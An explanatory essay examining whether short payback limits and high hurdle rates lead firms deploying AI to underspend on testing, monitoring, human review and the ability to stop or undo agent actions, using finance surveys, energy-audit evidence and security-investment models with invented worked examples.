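# Short payback horizons and spending on safety by firms that deploy AI

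## How firms decide what to spend on AI testing, monitoring and oversight

Firms that use artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how much to spend to keep it from causing harm or loss. This safety spending covers testing a system before release, monitoring it while it runs, paying people to check what it does, and keeping some way to stop it or undo its actions. Firms normally make this decision with the same financial tools they apply to a new machine or warehouse. One such tool is the payback period, the time until a project's net savings or earnings equal its initial cost. A firm that requires a short payback period rejects projects that recover their cost slowly. It is an open question whether this requirement makes firms spend too little on AI safety, and low spending has rival explanations.

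The deployer decides what to spend on testing, monitoring and oversight. A deployer is a firm that uses an AI system in its own operations or products, whether or not it built the model. The developer builds the underlying model and supplies it. If a bank answers its customers with a rented language model, the bank is the deployer and the company that trained the model is the developer. The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. Article 3 defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use. A "provider" under the Act develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that builds its own system and runs it under its own name is therefore both a provider and a deployer.

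A third firm often operates between the developer of an AI model and the firm that deploys it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions over several steps. In its supply chain, companies that sell agent platforms or finished agents come between the model's developer and the deployer. The guide still holds the deploying organisation accountable for what its agents do. A practical reason for this is that the deployer chooses which databases the agent can change and which payments it can make, and a developer testing a model in advance knows neither.

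### What a deployer buys

IMDA advises deployers to test before release whether an agent completes its task correctly, follows company procedure (including asking for approval when it should), calls the right software tools with the right permissions, and handles errors. Because an agent can behave differently when given the same input twice, IMDA recommends running tests many times, on varied data, in a setting that resembles real operation. Building that setting and the test data is mostly a one-off cost, but some of it recurs because IMDA also recommends testing after release in case the model or its surroundings change.

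Tests will miss some problems however much a firm spends on them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible sequences of actions beforehand, and that thorough testing of multi-step behaviour costs too much for most deployers. Monitoring is meant to catch what tests miss. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sort monitoring into six kinds by what it tracks: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and wider effects on society. A deployer pays once to install logging and set alert thresholds, then pays every year for computing and for staff to read the alerts.

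The paper draws on a literature review and three workshops held in 2025. Several participants complained of the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", and some thought organisations may avoid monitoring because of the expense. These anonymous workshop remarks are good evidence that practitioners regard cost as an obstacle, but they are not evidence of how many firms skip monitoring.

Human review differs from the other purchases in that its cost grows with use. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) gives a formula for it. Suppose a case, such as an insurance claim, takes N decisions on average. A decision the system makes alone costs a, a decision passed to a person costs h, and the system passes R decisions per case to a person. Then:

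cost per case = a × N + (h − a) × R

If each case involves ten decisions, at 5 cents each for the system and $4 each for a person (invented figures), passing one decision in ten to a person costs $4.45 per case and passing three in ten costs $12.35. At 100,000 cases a year, the difference is $790,000. The paper also adds a penalty for each wrong decision that no person checked. If 2% of unchecked decisions are wrong, the heavier review prevents 0.04 errors per case and costs $7.90 more, so it pays for itself only when an error costs more than about $198. A deployer would do better than this by sending people the most doubtful decisions first. But the formula is optimistic because it includes no penalty for errors in decisions that a person has reviewed. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and cite research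 suggesting that long use of automated systems wears down the skills an overseer needs. They want deployers to train overseers, rotate them and give them practice in the underlying work, which adds ongoing costs.

Firms may not budget for much of their AI oversight as safety spending. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers who use coding agents and found them doing four kinds of oversight work: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, watching it live, and reviewing the result. The sample is narrow, since 12 of the 17 worked at the researchers' own company. But because these programmers oversee agents while doing the software work they are paid for, the cost of that oversight would be hard to identify in a firm's accounts.

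Finally, a deployer can buy the ability to stop an agent or reverse what it did. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that reviewing actions afterwards is not enough when an agent sends emails to outsiders, moves money or changes live databases, if the remaining risk to people would be unacceptable. In those cases the deployer needs confirmation prompts before the action and, where feasible, an undo function. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shut-offs and rollbacks may not work for irreversible actions. It also points out that oversight can undermine the main attraction of an agent, which is that it works without supervision. A firm that makes an agent wait for approval loses some of the labour savings it hoped for.

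| What the deployer buys | Mostly one-off | Recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Test environment, test data, first round of tests | New tests when the model, tools or task change |
| Monitoring in use | Logging, alert thresholds | Computing, storage, staff who handle alerts |
| Human review | Choosing checkpoints, first training | Reviewers' time, refresher training, audits of approvals |
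| Stopping and reversing | Shut-off, confirmation prompts, undo functions | Maintenance, delay to the agent's work |

Recurring costs can easily exceed set-up costs. When the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2021) estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Five years of maintenance would cost about €357,000, more than the highest set-up estimate. The requirement applies to providers of high-risk systems and the estimate is old, so only the ratio of maintenance to set-up costs is relevant here.

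The law requires some of this spending. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must assign competent people to oversee them, monitor their operation, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend a system that they have reason to think presents a risk. The Act does not set a budget for these duties, so each firm decides how many reviewers to hire and how closely to monitor its systems.

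### Payback, discounting and net present value

The simplest way to judge an investment is by its payback period, which is its initial cost divided by its yearly net gain. A firm compares this with its payback limit, the longest payback period it will accept. *Energy Efficiency's Role in Business Investment* (Russell, 2011) gives the example of a $1 million energy project that saves $250,000 a year for ten years. A company with a two-year limit rejects the project because its payback period is four years. Yet by Russell's calculation, the project would return $228,153 more than it cost, after tax and in today's money.

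Stating a future sum in "today's money" means discounting it. A firm that can earn 10% a year turns $100 now into $110 next year, so a promise of $110 next year is worth $100 to it now. Similarly, $100 due in one year is worth $90.91 today, and $100 due in five years is worth $62.09. The present value of a sum due in t years is that sum divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly rate. A project's net present value is its discounted future gains minus its discounted future costs and its initial cost. If it is positive, the project earns more than the rate r.

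Many firms use their hurdle rate, the lowest annual return they require before approving a project, as the discount rate r. A firm can set this rate well above what it pays lenders and shareholders for capital. A higher rate gives less weight to later years.

Graham and Harvey (2002), in *How do CFOs make capital budgeting and capital structure decisions?*, repeat the standard textbook complaints that the payback method ignores the time value of money, ignores everything that happens after the cutoff, and usually relies on an arbitrary cutoff. More than half of the CFOs in their 1999 survey still used it always or almost always. Many of them presumably also used net present value, which was even more popular.

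### A monitoring system for $400,000

Suppose a firm that deploys AI is considering a monitoring system that costs $400,000 to install and $100,000 a year to run. The firm estimates that the system will reduce its expected loss by $300,000 a year for five years. Expected loss is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by what the event would cost. The net gain is $200,000 a year, so the payback period is two years.

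| Year | Net gain | Worth today at 10% | Worth today at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$400,000 | −$400,000 | −$400,000 |
| 1 | $200,000 | $181,818 | $111,111 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $165,289 | $61,728 |
| 3 | $200,000 | $150,263 | $34,294 |
| 4 | $200,000 | $136,603 | $19,052 |
| 5 | $200,000 | $124,184 | $10,584 |
| Total | $600,000 | $358,157 | −$163,231 |

At a hurdle rate of 10%, the system is worth about $358,000 more than it costs, so the firm should buy it. At 80%, it is worth about $163,000 less than it costs. The break-even rate is about 41%.

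A firm with a one-year payback limit also rejects the system, since it would recover only half of its outlay in twelve months. This limit is stricter than an 80% hurdle rate, because a project with five equal yearly gains has to return about 97% annually to pay back within a year. Few boards would approve a 97% hurdle rate if someone proposed it explicitly, but a payback limit can have the same effect without anyone working out the rate.

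### Why safety spending fits these tools badly

The result in the example depends on the $300,000 yearly saving, which the firm has to estimate from probabilities that nobody has observed. Suppose the saving comes from reducing the chance of one kind of failure that would cost $5 million. The firm puts that chance at 8% a year without monitoring and 2% with it, so the expected yearly loss falls from $400,000 to $100,000. If monitoring in fact only lowers the chance to 5%, the yearly saving is $150,000, the net gain is $50,000, and payback takes eight years for a system that lasts five. Net present value at a 10% discount rate falls to about −$210,000, so an error of three percentage points is enough to turn a good investment into a bad one.

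The deployer has little data to narrow the range. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said that firms lack incentives to report AI incidents, and that efforts to track incidents rely heavily on news coverage. Existing databases each apply their own criteria. A manager who writes 8% in a proposal may find it hard to defend that figure to a finance department that prefers 3%.

It also remains unclear afterwards whether monitoring was worth buying. At a failure risk of 8% a year, a firm with no monitoring has about a 66% chance of getting through five years without a failure. So in about two cases out of three, it would have the same record of failures as a firm that had spent $900,000 on the system. The accounts show what the system cost to install and run, but not any failure it prevented. Payback limits cause trouble for energy projects too, but an energy manager can compare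 last year's bill with this year's. Russell points to the monthly cheques written to the energy supplier as proof of the cost of doing nothing. A deployer without monitoring sees no such regular cost from the risk it is running, only a very large one in the year a failure occurs.

Payback also needs an initial cost to recover, and human review has hardly any because almost all of its cost is wages. A firm will therefore tend to treat review as a yearly operating expense that it can cut in every budget round, while it assesses a monitoring system at least once as an investment. Who holds the budget may also matter. Russell observes that companies delegate energy projects to middle managers who track operating budgets and never see the effect on profit. In the division of labour that IMDA sketches, product teams do the testing and monitoring. If those teams also have to fund this work, they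 bear a guaranteed cost every year, while the firm as a whole would probably bear the cost of a $5 million failure.

### What it means to spend too little

IMDA points out to deployers that no amount of spending removes all risk, and asks them to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. A low safety budget therefore doesn't prove that a firm has made a mistake. Calling the budget too low requires a standard, and two are in use.

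A deployer underspends by its own standard when it passes up safety measures that would have made it better off. If its estimate of the loss is right, the firm that can raise money at 10% but refuses the $400,000 system because of a one-year payback limit gives up about $358,000 of its own value.

By society's standard, a deployer underspends when it passes up measures whose total benefit exceeds their cost, whoever receives the benefit. Suppose that, in the example, only $120,000 of the $300,000 that monitoring saves each year would have been the deployer's own loss, and the rest is external loss, which falls on other people or firms. The deployer now gains $20,000 a year after running costs. At 10%, the system's net present value to the deployer is about −$324,000, so it is right, on its own terms, to refuse. Society still forgoes the full $358,000 if the same 10% rate applies. Participants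 in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues seem to have had a similar problem in mind when they noted a lack of requirements or incentives for deployers "to worry about harms to human stakeholders".

A better investment rule could help the deployer that underspends by its own standard. But the deployer in the altered example has already calculated correctly, and it would keep refusing to buy the system until someone made it bear more of the loss or ordered it to buy.

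There are four competing explanations for low safety spending. The first is that firms set short payback limits, so they reject safety measures that would make them money but too slowly. Sceptics reply that low spending is often sound, because the benefits are uncertain and the money may be better spent elsewhere in the business. A third explanation is that firms weigh their own costs well enough but leave out the losses that customers, workers and other businesses would suffer. The fourth is that firms that skip safety work take on an unrecorded debt, because the gaps in their safeguards will have to be closed later, at a higher cost.

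## The view that short payback limits cause underspending

On this view, a deployer that spends little on safety usually does so because it rejects investments that pay back slowly, not because it has calculated that safety is a poor investment. Managers trust their forecasts for only a year or two ahead, so they favour projects that recover their cost within that time. But many safety measures, such as monitoring systems and access controls, cost money at the start and repay it over years by preventing losses. The firm therefore stops buying protection well before another dollar of it would earn less than the firm's cost of capital, which is the return its lenders and shareholders require.

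The $400,000 monitoring system is worth about $358,000 more than it costs over its full five years, discounted at 10%. A finance chief who counted only the first two years would conclude that it just breaks even, or falls about $53,000 short after discounting at the same rate.

How much actual underspending this view explains depends on how short firms' horizons are and how much the best level of protection changes with the horizon.

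### How finance chiefs choose investments

In a 2018 survey reported in Graham's *Presidential Address* (2022), US finance chiefs considered only the first two years of their companies' forecasts reliable, and recalled that the figure had been about three years in 2013. The expected life of new investment projects fell by one to two years over the same period, so the shorter forecasting horizon may well have affected what firms bought. Graham attributes the change to a limited ability to forecast, and not only to bad governance or outside pressure.

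Payback has also become more common since Graham and Harvey's 1999 survey. The table gives the share of finance chiefs who use each method always or almost always. Large firms are those with revenue above $1 billion.

| Method | Large firms, 1999 | Large firms, 2020 | Small firms, 1999 | Small firms, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payback period | 46% | 64% | 64% | 66% |
| Net present value | 85% | 77% | 68% | 40% |

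Among small firms, payback is now far more common than net present value. Based on their written comments, Graham suggests that these firms lack funding, time or financial expertise. Most large firms use both methods, and the survey had no question about which one they follow when the results conflict. The figures don't include firms' payback limits, so they can't show how many worthwhile projects firms reject by using payback.

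Hurdle rates are easier to compare with a benchmark. The firms in Graham's survey set hurdle rates averaging 15%, although they put their cost of capital at 9%. The gap was about seven percentage points at small firms and four at large ones. In a 2017 survey, only one company in five accepted every project that beat its stated hurdle rate, so the real barrier is often higher. Hurdle rates also changed by only two or three points over 35 years in which market interest rates fell by about ten.

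Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, reached a similar result with a different method. From transcripts of companies' calls with financial analysts, they collected the discount rates that about 3,000 firms mentioned. These rates exceeded the cost of capital by three percentage points on average, and the gap at US firms grew from three points in 2002 to five in 2020. Firms that raised their rate invested less in the following year, which links the stated rates to actual investment.

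Newer evidence is less favourable to the view. An October 2025 survey of 295 finance practitioners by the Association for Financial Professionals (AFP, 2026) found that 62% of organisations use their cost of capital as the hurdle rate. The other 38%, more often smaller or privately held firms, set it higher. Over 80% of respondents rated net present value, the internal rate of return (a project's yearly percentage return) and return on investment as important to decisions. According to Bank of England research reported by City AM in *'Sticky' hurdle rates contributing to resilient UK business investment*, about 45% of UK firms use a hurdle rate, and its use is concentrated among larger, more indebted firms that invest in tangible assets.

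A hurdle rate of 15% is too low to explain why firms would reject the monitoring system, which at that rate would still be worth about $270,000 more than it costs. If firms reject systems like this one because of their short horizons, they must be applying a much stricter test than the average stated hurdle rate.

### What manufacturers did with free energy audits

There is evidence that manufacturers apply such a test to energy-saving projects. The US Department of Energy pays for teams of engineering students and faculty to visit small and medium-sized factories and recommend energy-saving projects, at no charge to the factory. Some months later, the teams call back to ask which projects the factory carried out. *Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) analysed 38,920 of these recommendations, made to 9,034 factories between 1981 and 2000.

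The average project would cost $7,400 and save about $5,600 a year. The average payback period was 1.29 years, yet the plants adopted only 53% of the projects. By the auditors' estimates, the rejected projects would have cost $186 million and saved $117 million a year, so as a group they would have paid for themselves in about 19 months.

Anderson and Newell then estimated a payback limit for each plant that had adopted some projects and rejected others, using the midpoint between the longest payback it had accepted and the shortest it had refused. The median limit was 1.2 years and the mean 1.4. About 79% of plants had a limit below two years and so would have turned down the monitoring system. For a project that lasts ten years, the median and mean limits imply hurdle rates of about 80% and 70%, and the published article gives a general range of 50% to 100%. The working-paper version, *Information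 Programs for Technology Adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2002), reports that most plants required payback within 15 months, a hurdle rate of 80% or more.

The plants also gave more weight to the initial cost than to the yearly savings. A 10% rise in cost lowered the chance of adoption by about 0.8 percentage points, while a 10% rise in savings increased it by only 0.6. Anderson and Newell put the difference at about 40%. A manager who looked only at the payback period, which is cost divided by yearly savings, would respond equally to both. They also cite surveys in which firms treated $5,000 as a large investment and put projects of $10,000 or more through a stricter capital budget. If deployers behave similarly, they will be less likely to adopt a safeguard that costs a lot to install than a cheaper one with the same payback period.

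Energy makes a good comparison because its savings show up on the next bill and are far more certain than avoided accidents. A plant that saves energy also keeps the whole saving, so it can't have refused because the money would go to somebody else. It also knew about the opportunity, because the auditors had just described it. If managers refuse a fairly sure saving because it takes two years to recover the cost, we should expect them to be at least as reluctant to pay for an uncertain one.

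One weakness of this inference is that the auditors may have overestimated the savings. Anderson and Newell cite studies of energy programmes run by utilities, in which actual savings were typically 50% to 80% of those predicted. If that was true here, and managers knew it, the true median limit was between 1.5 and 2.4 years, which implies a hurdle rate of about 66% at the shorter limit and 40% at the longer. Both rates are still more than twice the 15% that finance chiefs report.

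A more serious problem is that payback explains only part of what the plants did. If they had applied a strict limit, adoption should have been close to 100% for very quick projects and close to zero for slow ones. Instead it ranged from about 70% for projects with almost immediate payback to about 30% for projects with a payback of nine years, so other factors must have mattered a great deal. The midpoint method would also tend to show a short limit for a plant that chose projects for reasons unrelated to payback, because most of the recommended projects had short paybacks. But Anderson and Newell also cite evidence for short limits that doesn't rely on this method. In a follow-up survey of audited plants, 85% said that they considered paybacks longer than two years unattractive.

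The reasons plants gave for rejecting projects don't show whether short payback limits cause underspending. Anderson and Newell classed up to 93% of the reasons as possibly economic and up to 82% as possibly institutional. The overlap is large because answers such as "still considering" fit several categories. Some rejections surely reflected costs that the auditors missed, such as halted production, and a high hurdle rate can be a reasonable response to such costs.

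The plants also differed from many AI deployers, because they needed sales below $100 million and fewer than 500 employees to qualify for an audit. A bad accident can also threaten a firm's survival, which a high energy bill rarely does, so managers may accept longer paybacks on safety than on energy. The audits are therefore good evidence that many smaller firms apply very short payback limits to routine savings, but weaker evidence that AI deployers apply them to safety.

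### How much protection is worth buying

To estimate the effect of a short horizon on safety spending, we need to know how much a firm should spend. The standard model, from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), describes a firm that holds data worth protecting. Let L be the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that somebody attempts one, and let v be the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The expected loss is then vL.

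If the firm spends z dollars on security, the probability that an attempt succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb call S the security breach probability function. They assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite amount of spending brings it to zero. The firm's expected gain is the loss it avoids minus what it spends:

expected net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

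The firm should keep spending until the last dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss. If S_z is the change in S for each extra dollar, which is negative, the best amount z* satisfies:

−S_z(z*, v) × L = 1

To get further, one has to choose a shape for S. The simpler of Gordon and Loeb's two classes is:

S(z, v) = v / (1 + αz)^β

Here α is positive and β is at least 1, and spending is more effective when either is higher. Suppose that β is 1, α is 1 per $100,000, and the expected loss vL is $400,000. The first $100,000 of security spending halves the expected loss to $200,000. A second $100,000 would lower it only to about $133,000, saving about $67,000, which is less than the amount spent, so the firm should stop at $100,000.

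In this example the firm spends 25% of its expected loss, which is the most that is ever worthwhile when β is 1. The best outlay as a share of expected loss is (√x − 1)/x, where x stands for αvL, and this share peaks at 25% when x is 4. Higher values of β raise the maximum towards 1/e, or about 37%. Gordon and Loeb proved that the best outlay stays below 37% of expected loss for every function in this class and in their second class, S(z, v) = v^(αz+1). In the second class it can be best to spend nothing on the most vulnerable data, because a given sum does little to protect it.

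The 37% result depends on these function classes, and other researchers have found breach functions for which the best level of spending is higher. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm already has some security in place, that new measures have no fixed cost, and that the possible loss is not catastrophic. AI safeguards often do have fixed costs. For example, a half-built undo function may be useless.

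*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless applies the result to firms that use AI agents. It advises them to spend no more than a third of the expected harm from an agent's actions on human review, automatic cut-offs and record-keeping. This is a reasonable reminder that the first controls usually do the most good, but it is too strict as a fixed limit, since nobody has shown that AI safeguards follow either of Gordon and Loeb's function classes.

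The model also cannot represent a payback limit, because it covers a single period in which the firm spends the money and gets the benefit immediately. It therefore leaves out the time value of money and treats a safeguard that works for ten years the same as one that works for a month.

### Adding time to the model

Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021), in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*, removed this restriction. They treat protection as a stock of assets K, measured in dollars, which includes software, equipment and trained staff. The stock loses a share δ of its value every year as equipment ages and threats change. This is the depreciation rate. New spending adds to the stock. If the firm would lose VD dollars a year with no protection, then with protection K its yearly loss is:

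yearly loss = VD / (1 + αK)^β

The firm chooses its spending over time to maximise the discounted value of the losses it avoids minus what it spends. Krutilla and colleagues solve this with optimal control theory, but they show that a simpler calculation gives the same long-run answer. Holding K dollars of protection costs the firm (r + δ)K a year. Of this, rK is the return the firm gives up by tying its money up in protection, where r is its required return, and δK is the cost of replacing what wears out. The yearly net benefit is therefore:

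net benefit = VD × [1 − 1/(1 + αK)^β] − (r + δ)K

Differentiating this with respect to K and setting the result to zero gives the condition for the best stock:

αβVD / (1 + αK)^(1+β) = r + δ

The left side is the yearly loss that one more dollar of protection would avoid, and the right side is the yearly cost of holding that dollar. Solving for K gives:

K = (1/α) × [(αβVD / (r + δ))^(1/(1+β)) − 1]

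A payback limit can be entered in this formula as a required return. If a firm maintains a safeguard indefinitely and subtracts the upkeep from its yearly gain, a payback limit of P years is the same as a required return of 1/P a year. A limit of 15 months, or 1.25 years, is therefore a required return of 80% a year.

Suppose β is 1, α is 1 per $100,000, and an unprotected deployer would lose $1 million a year. With these invented figures, K is $100,000 × [√(10/(r + δ)) − 1]. The table compares a patient firm that requires a 10% return with an impatient one that requires 80%.

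| Depreciation rate | Best stock at 10% | Best stock at 80% | Reduction | Yearly loss left at 10% | Yearly loss left at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $607,100 | $233,300 | 62% | $141,400 | $300,000 |
| 30% | $400,000 | $201,500 | 50% | $200,000 | $331,700 |
| 100% | $201,500 | $135,700 | 33% | $331,700 | $424,300 |

At a depreciation rate of 30%, impatience halves the stock of protection and raises the yearly loss by about $132,000. At 100%, the firm has to spend the full value of the stock every year to maintain it. Impatience matters less in this case, because even a patient firm would buy such a safeguard only if it earned back its cost quickly. Raising the required return from 10% to 80% multiplies the yearly cost of holding protection by 2.75 when depreciation is 30%, but by only 1.64 when it is 100%.

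The short horizon also costs the firm itself money. If the impatient firm could in fact raise money at 10%, then by holding too little protection it gives up about $84,000 of net benefit a year when depreciation is 10%, $52,000 when it is 30%, and $20,000 when it is 100%.

This pattern does not depend much on the invented figures. For any β, impatience multiplies the remaining loss by a factor that shrinks as depreciation rises, as long as some protection is worth buying at both rates. The dollar reduction in the stock also shrinks, but the percentage reduction does not always. If the unprotected loss were only $200,000 a year, the impatient firm would cut a safeguard with 30% depreciation by 72% and one with 100% depreciation by 84%, although the second cut would be much smaller in dollars.

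How much a deployer underspends depends heavily on the return it requires. If it used the 15% hurdle rate that Graham's finance chiefs reported, instead of their 9% cost of capital, its best stock at 30% depreciation would fall from about $406,000 to $371,000. That 9% reduction is well within the uncertainty about the expected loss. The view that short horizons cause serious underspending therefore holds only if deployers judge safety as the audited plants judged energy projects, rather than by the hurdle rates that finance chiefs report in surveys.

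The table also shows that an outsider cannot infer a firm's motives from its budget alone. A stock of $201,500 is the best choice both for an impatient firm with fairly durable safeguards and for a patient firm whose safeguards need complete renewal every year.

Krutilla and colleagues' model also changes what the 37% limit applies to. For their breach function, the yearly cost of holding protection, (r + δ)K, should still never exceed 37% of the yearly loss, but the stock of protection can be worth much more, up to 0.37/(r + δ) times the yearly loss. With 10% depreciation and a 10% required return, the best stock in the example is $607,100. A deployer that applied the one-third rule in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* by comparing a safeguard's purchase price with one year of expected harm would stop at about $333,000, so the rule would have much the same effect as a short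 payback limit.

### Which AI safeguards last

The effect of a short horizon on AI safety therefore depends on how long safeguards stay useful, and there is little data on this even for ordinary computer security. Krutilla and colleagues assume depreciation rates of 10% to 33%, a range they describe as illustrative. Their main evidence is that large organisations replace their computer equipment every three to five years, while smaller ones may wait up to ten. AI safeguards could well lose value faster, because both the deployer's system and the threats to it change.

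*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) extends Gordon and Loeb's model to a firm that decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security at the same time. The model separates two kinds of security work. Monitoring, threat detection and incident response are yearly expenses that lower the chance of a breach in the same period. Access controls, data compartments and limits on what a system may do form a structure that the firm inherits from earlier decisions and can change only slowly. This structure determines how much damage a breach does. These are modelling assumptions, not measurements, but they match how the two kinds of work usually proceed.

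If Choi's division is roughly right, a short payback limit should mostly affect the second group. A firm pays to redesign its access controls now but gets the benefit over many years, during which it may replace its AI model several times. Putting this work off may limit how much AI the firm deploys, as well as making it less safe. In Choi's model, when possible losses are high and controls are weak, a more capable AI system can lead the firm to deploy less AI because the extra risk outweighs the extra output. Better containment makes this less likely.

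Some parts of testing and monitoring last longer than others. The environment in which a deployer tests its agents can serve for years, and logging software also lasts, but tests written around one model's faults may be of little use for the next, and people have to read alerts every day. Some of the return on security spending can also come very quickly. Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*, model cyberattacks that arrive in bursts and protection that becomes obsolete over time. In their simulations, a firm does better if it raises its spending as soon as attacks begin than if it follows a fixed plan. Even a manager with a very short horizon therefore has reason to spend more during a burst.

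The payback horizon should hardly matter for human review, which has almost no initial cost to recover. If a deployer employs too few reviewers, we need an explanation other than its payback limit, such as pressure on this year's operating budget or losses that fall on other people.

If this view is right, researchers should find that deployers with tight payback limits lag behind others in access controls, test environments and undo functions, but spend about as much on reviewers and on staff who handle alerts. If these deployers spend less on everything, something besides the payback limit is probably affecting their spending. Studies of workplace injuries and data breaches at firms under short-term pressure test more directly whether such pressure leads to harm.

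## The view that low spending is often a sound decision

A deployer can also spend little on safety because it has correctly calculated that spending more wouldn't be worth it. If it doesn't yet know how its AI system will fail, it may do better to buy some basic protection, watch what goes wrong and fix that. It may also expect the next model to make today's safeguards useless, or find that incidents cost it less than preventing them would. On this view, an incident at a firm with a small safety budget doesn't show that the firm should have spent more.

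### Learning from attacks

The argument for learning from attacks comes from computer security. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a defender who owns an asset worth $1 million and faces 25 possible kinds of attack, each blocked by a separate defence. The defender ranks the attacks by its estimate of what each would cost the attacker, starting at $15,000 and rising in steps of $1,000. The attacker knows the true costs and, in each round, carries out the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000.

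A defender who knew the true cost of each attack would block the eleven cheapest, which cost between $15,000 and $25,000. If attackers gain what the defender loses, none of the remaining attacks would then be worth trying. Böhme and Moore next let the true costs differ from the defender's estimates. They compare a defender who must choose every defence at the start with one who can add defences after each round.

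| Uncertainty about attack costs | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One choice:** defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
| **Repeated choice:** defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

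At an uncertainty level of 1, a defender who can add defences later starts with nine instead of twelve. It suffers more attacks but wastes less on defences it turns out not to need, and its return rises from 31% to 53%. At level 4, a defender with only one choice buys nothing, because it can't tell which defences would help, while one who can add more later starts with seven. The option to add defences later can therefore raise initial spending as well as lower it.

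British banks had a similar experience when they replaced signatures with PINs for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, as they had expected, but fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present much faster than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began issuing card readers that check PINs for online purchases too.

A deployer can use the same strategy when its failures are small and visible. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent approve refunds of up to $50. Customers will find ways to trick the agent that the retailer could not have foreseen. But each improper refund costs at most $50 and appears in the refund records, so the retailer can launch with a few checks and add others as it learns which tricks work.

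### When it is cheaper to fix things first

The model's conditions favour learning. An attack costs only 2.5% of the asset's value, the defender always notices it, and the missing defence is still available in the next round. When Böhme and Moore added defences that need a large upfront investment, the defender who could choose repeatedly bought more protection at the start, at least under moderate uncertainty.

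A simple calculation shows how much the other conditions matter. Suppose a firm can fix a possible weakness now at a cost of c. There is a probability p that the weakness is real. If it is, it will cause m failures, each costing L, before the firm notices and repairs it, and the late repair will cost k times as much as the early one. Ignoring interest, waiting is cheaper when:

p × (m × L + k × c) < c

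In an invented example, an early fix costs $50,000, and there is a 10% chance that the weakness is real and causes one failure costing $200,000. If late repair costs the same as early repair, waiting costs $25,000 on average and the firm should wait. If late repair costs ten times as much, waiting costs $70,000 on average and the firm should fix the weakness now. The two choices break even when late repair costs six times as much as early repair.

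Fixing an agent's access rights late could easily be that expensive. A firm that has reorganised a department around an agent with unrestricted access to its databases may have to redo much of that work to limit that access. Logs are an extreme case, since no amount of money will recreate records the firm never kept.

Slow detection also reverses the result. If the failure happens three times before anyone notices, the expected cost of waiting rises to $65,000 even when late repair is cheap. A firm that plans to learn from its incidents needs monitoring to find them, so the argument supports low initial spending on specific defences only if the firm has fairly good logs and alerts from the first day.

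If a single failure costs $5 million, waiting costs about $505,000 on average, ten times the price of the early fix. If the failure bankrupts the firm, the firm can't apply the lesson later. A later fix also can't reverse some failures that the firm survives, such as a payment it can't recover or an injury to a customer.

Firms also learn less from accidents than from attacks. An attacker searches for the weakest point, so the defender learns from each attack where to spend next. An AI system's rare mistake on an unusual case doesn't come from such a search, and a worse weakness may go undiscovered for years. Böhme and Moore note that their model covers only the defender's private costs, and that governments may still need to act where a firm's insecurity harms others.

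### Waiting for the technology to settle

A deployer can have a good reason to wait even when it knows exactly what might go wrong. Suppose a safeguard costs $300,000, and there is a 50% chance that a change of model will make it obsolete in six months. A firm that buys now pays $300,000 and has an even chance of paying the same again, so it spends $450,000 on average. A firm that waits six months pays $300,000 once, plus whatever losses the safeguard would have prevented in the meantime. Waiting is therefore cheaper if those losses are below $150,000, which is the safeguard's price multiplied by the chance that it becomes obsolete. Discounting at 10% a year raises this threshold only to about $157,000.

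This threshold applies to expected losses, so a small chance of a very large loss can exceed it. A 2% chance of losing $5 million during the six months is an expected loss of $100,000, so the firm should wait. If the possible loss is $50 million instead, the expected loss is $1 million and the firm should buy immediately.

The threshold also falls if part of the safeguard will still work after the model changes. If the firm would have to replace only $100,000 worth of tests, waiting makes sense only when the losses are below $50,000. The firm could split the purchase, building the durable parts now and leaving the model-specific tests until later. It could also restrict what the AI system does until the safeguard is ready. A firm that postpones the safeguard but launches the system at full scale ignores the benefit of delaying the full launch as well.

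Waiting only helps if the uncertainty ends. If a safeguard has a new 50% chance of becoming obsolete every six months, a firm that found it best to wait the first time will do so every time and never buy. That may be the right decision if replacing the safeguard so often costs more than the losses it prevents. But then the firm has decided against the safeguard altogether, and it should say so instead of calling the decision a delay.

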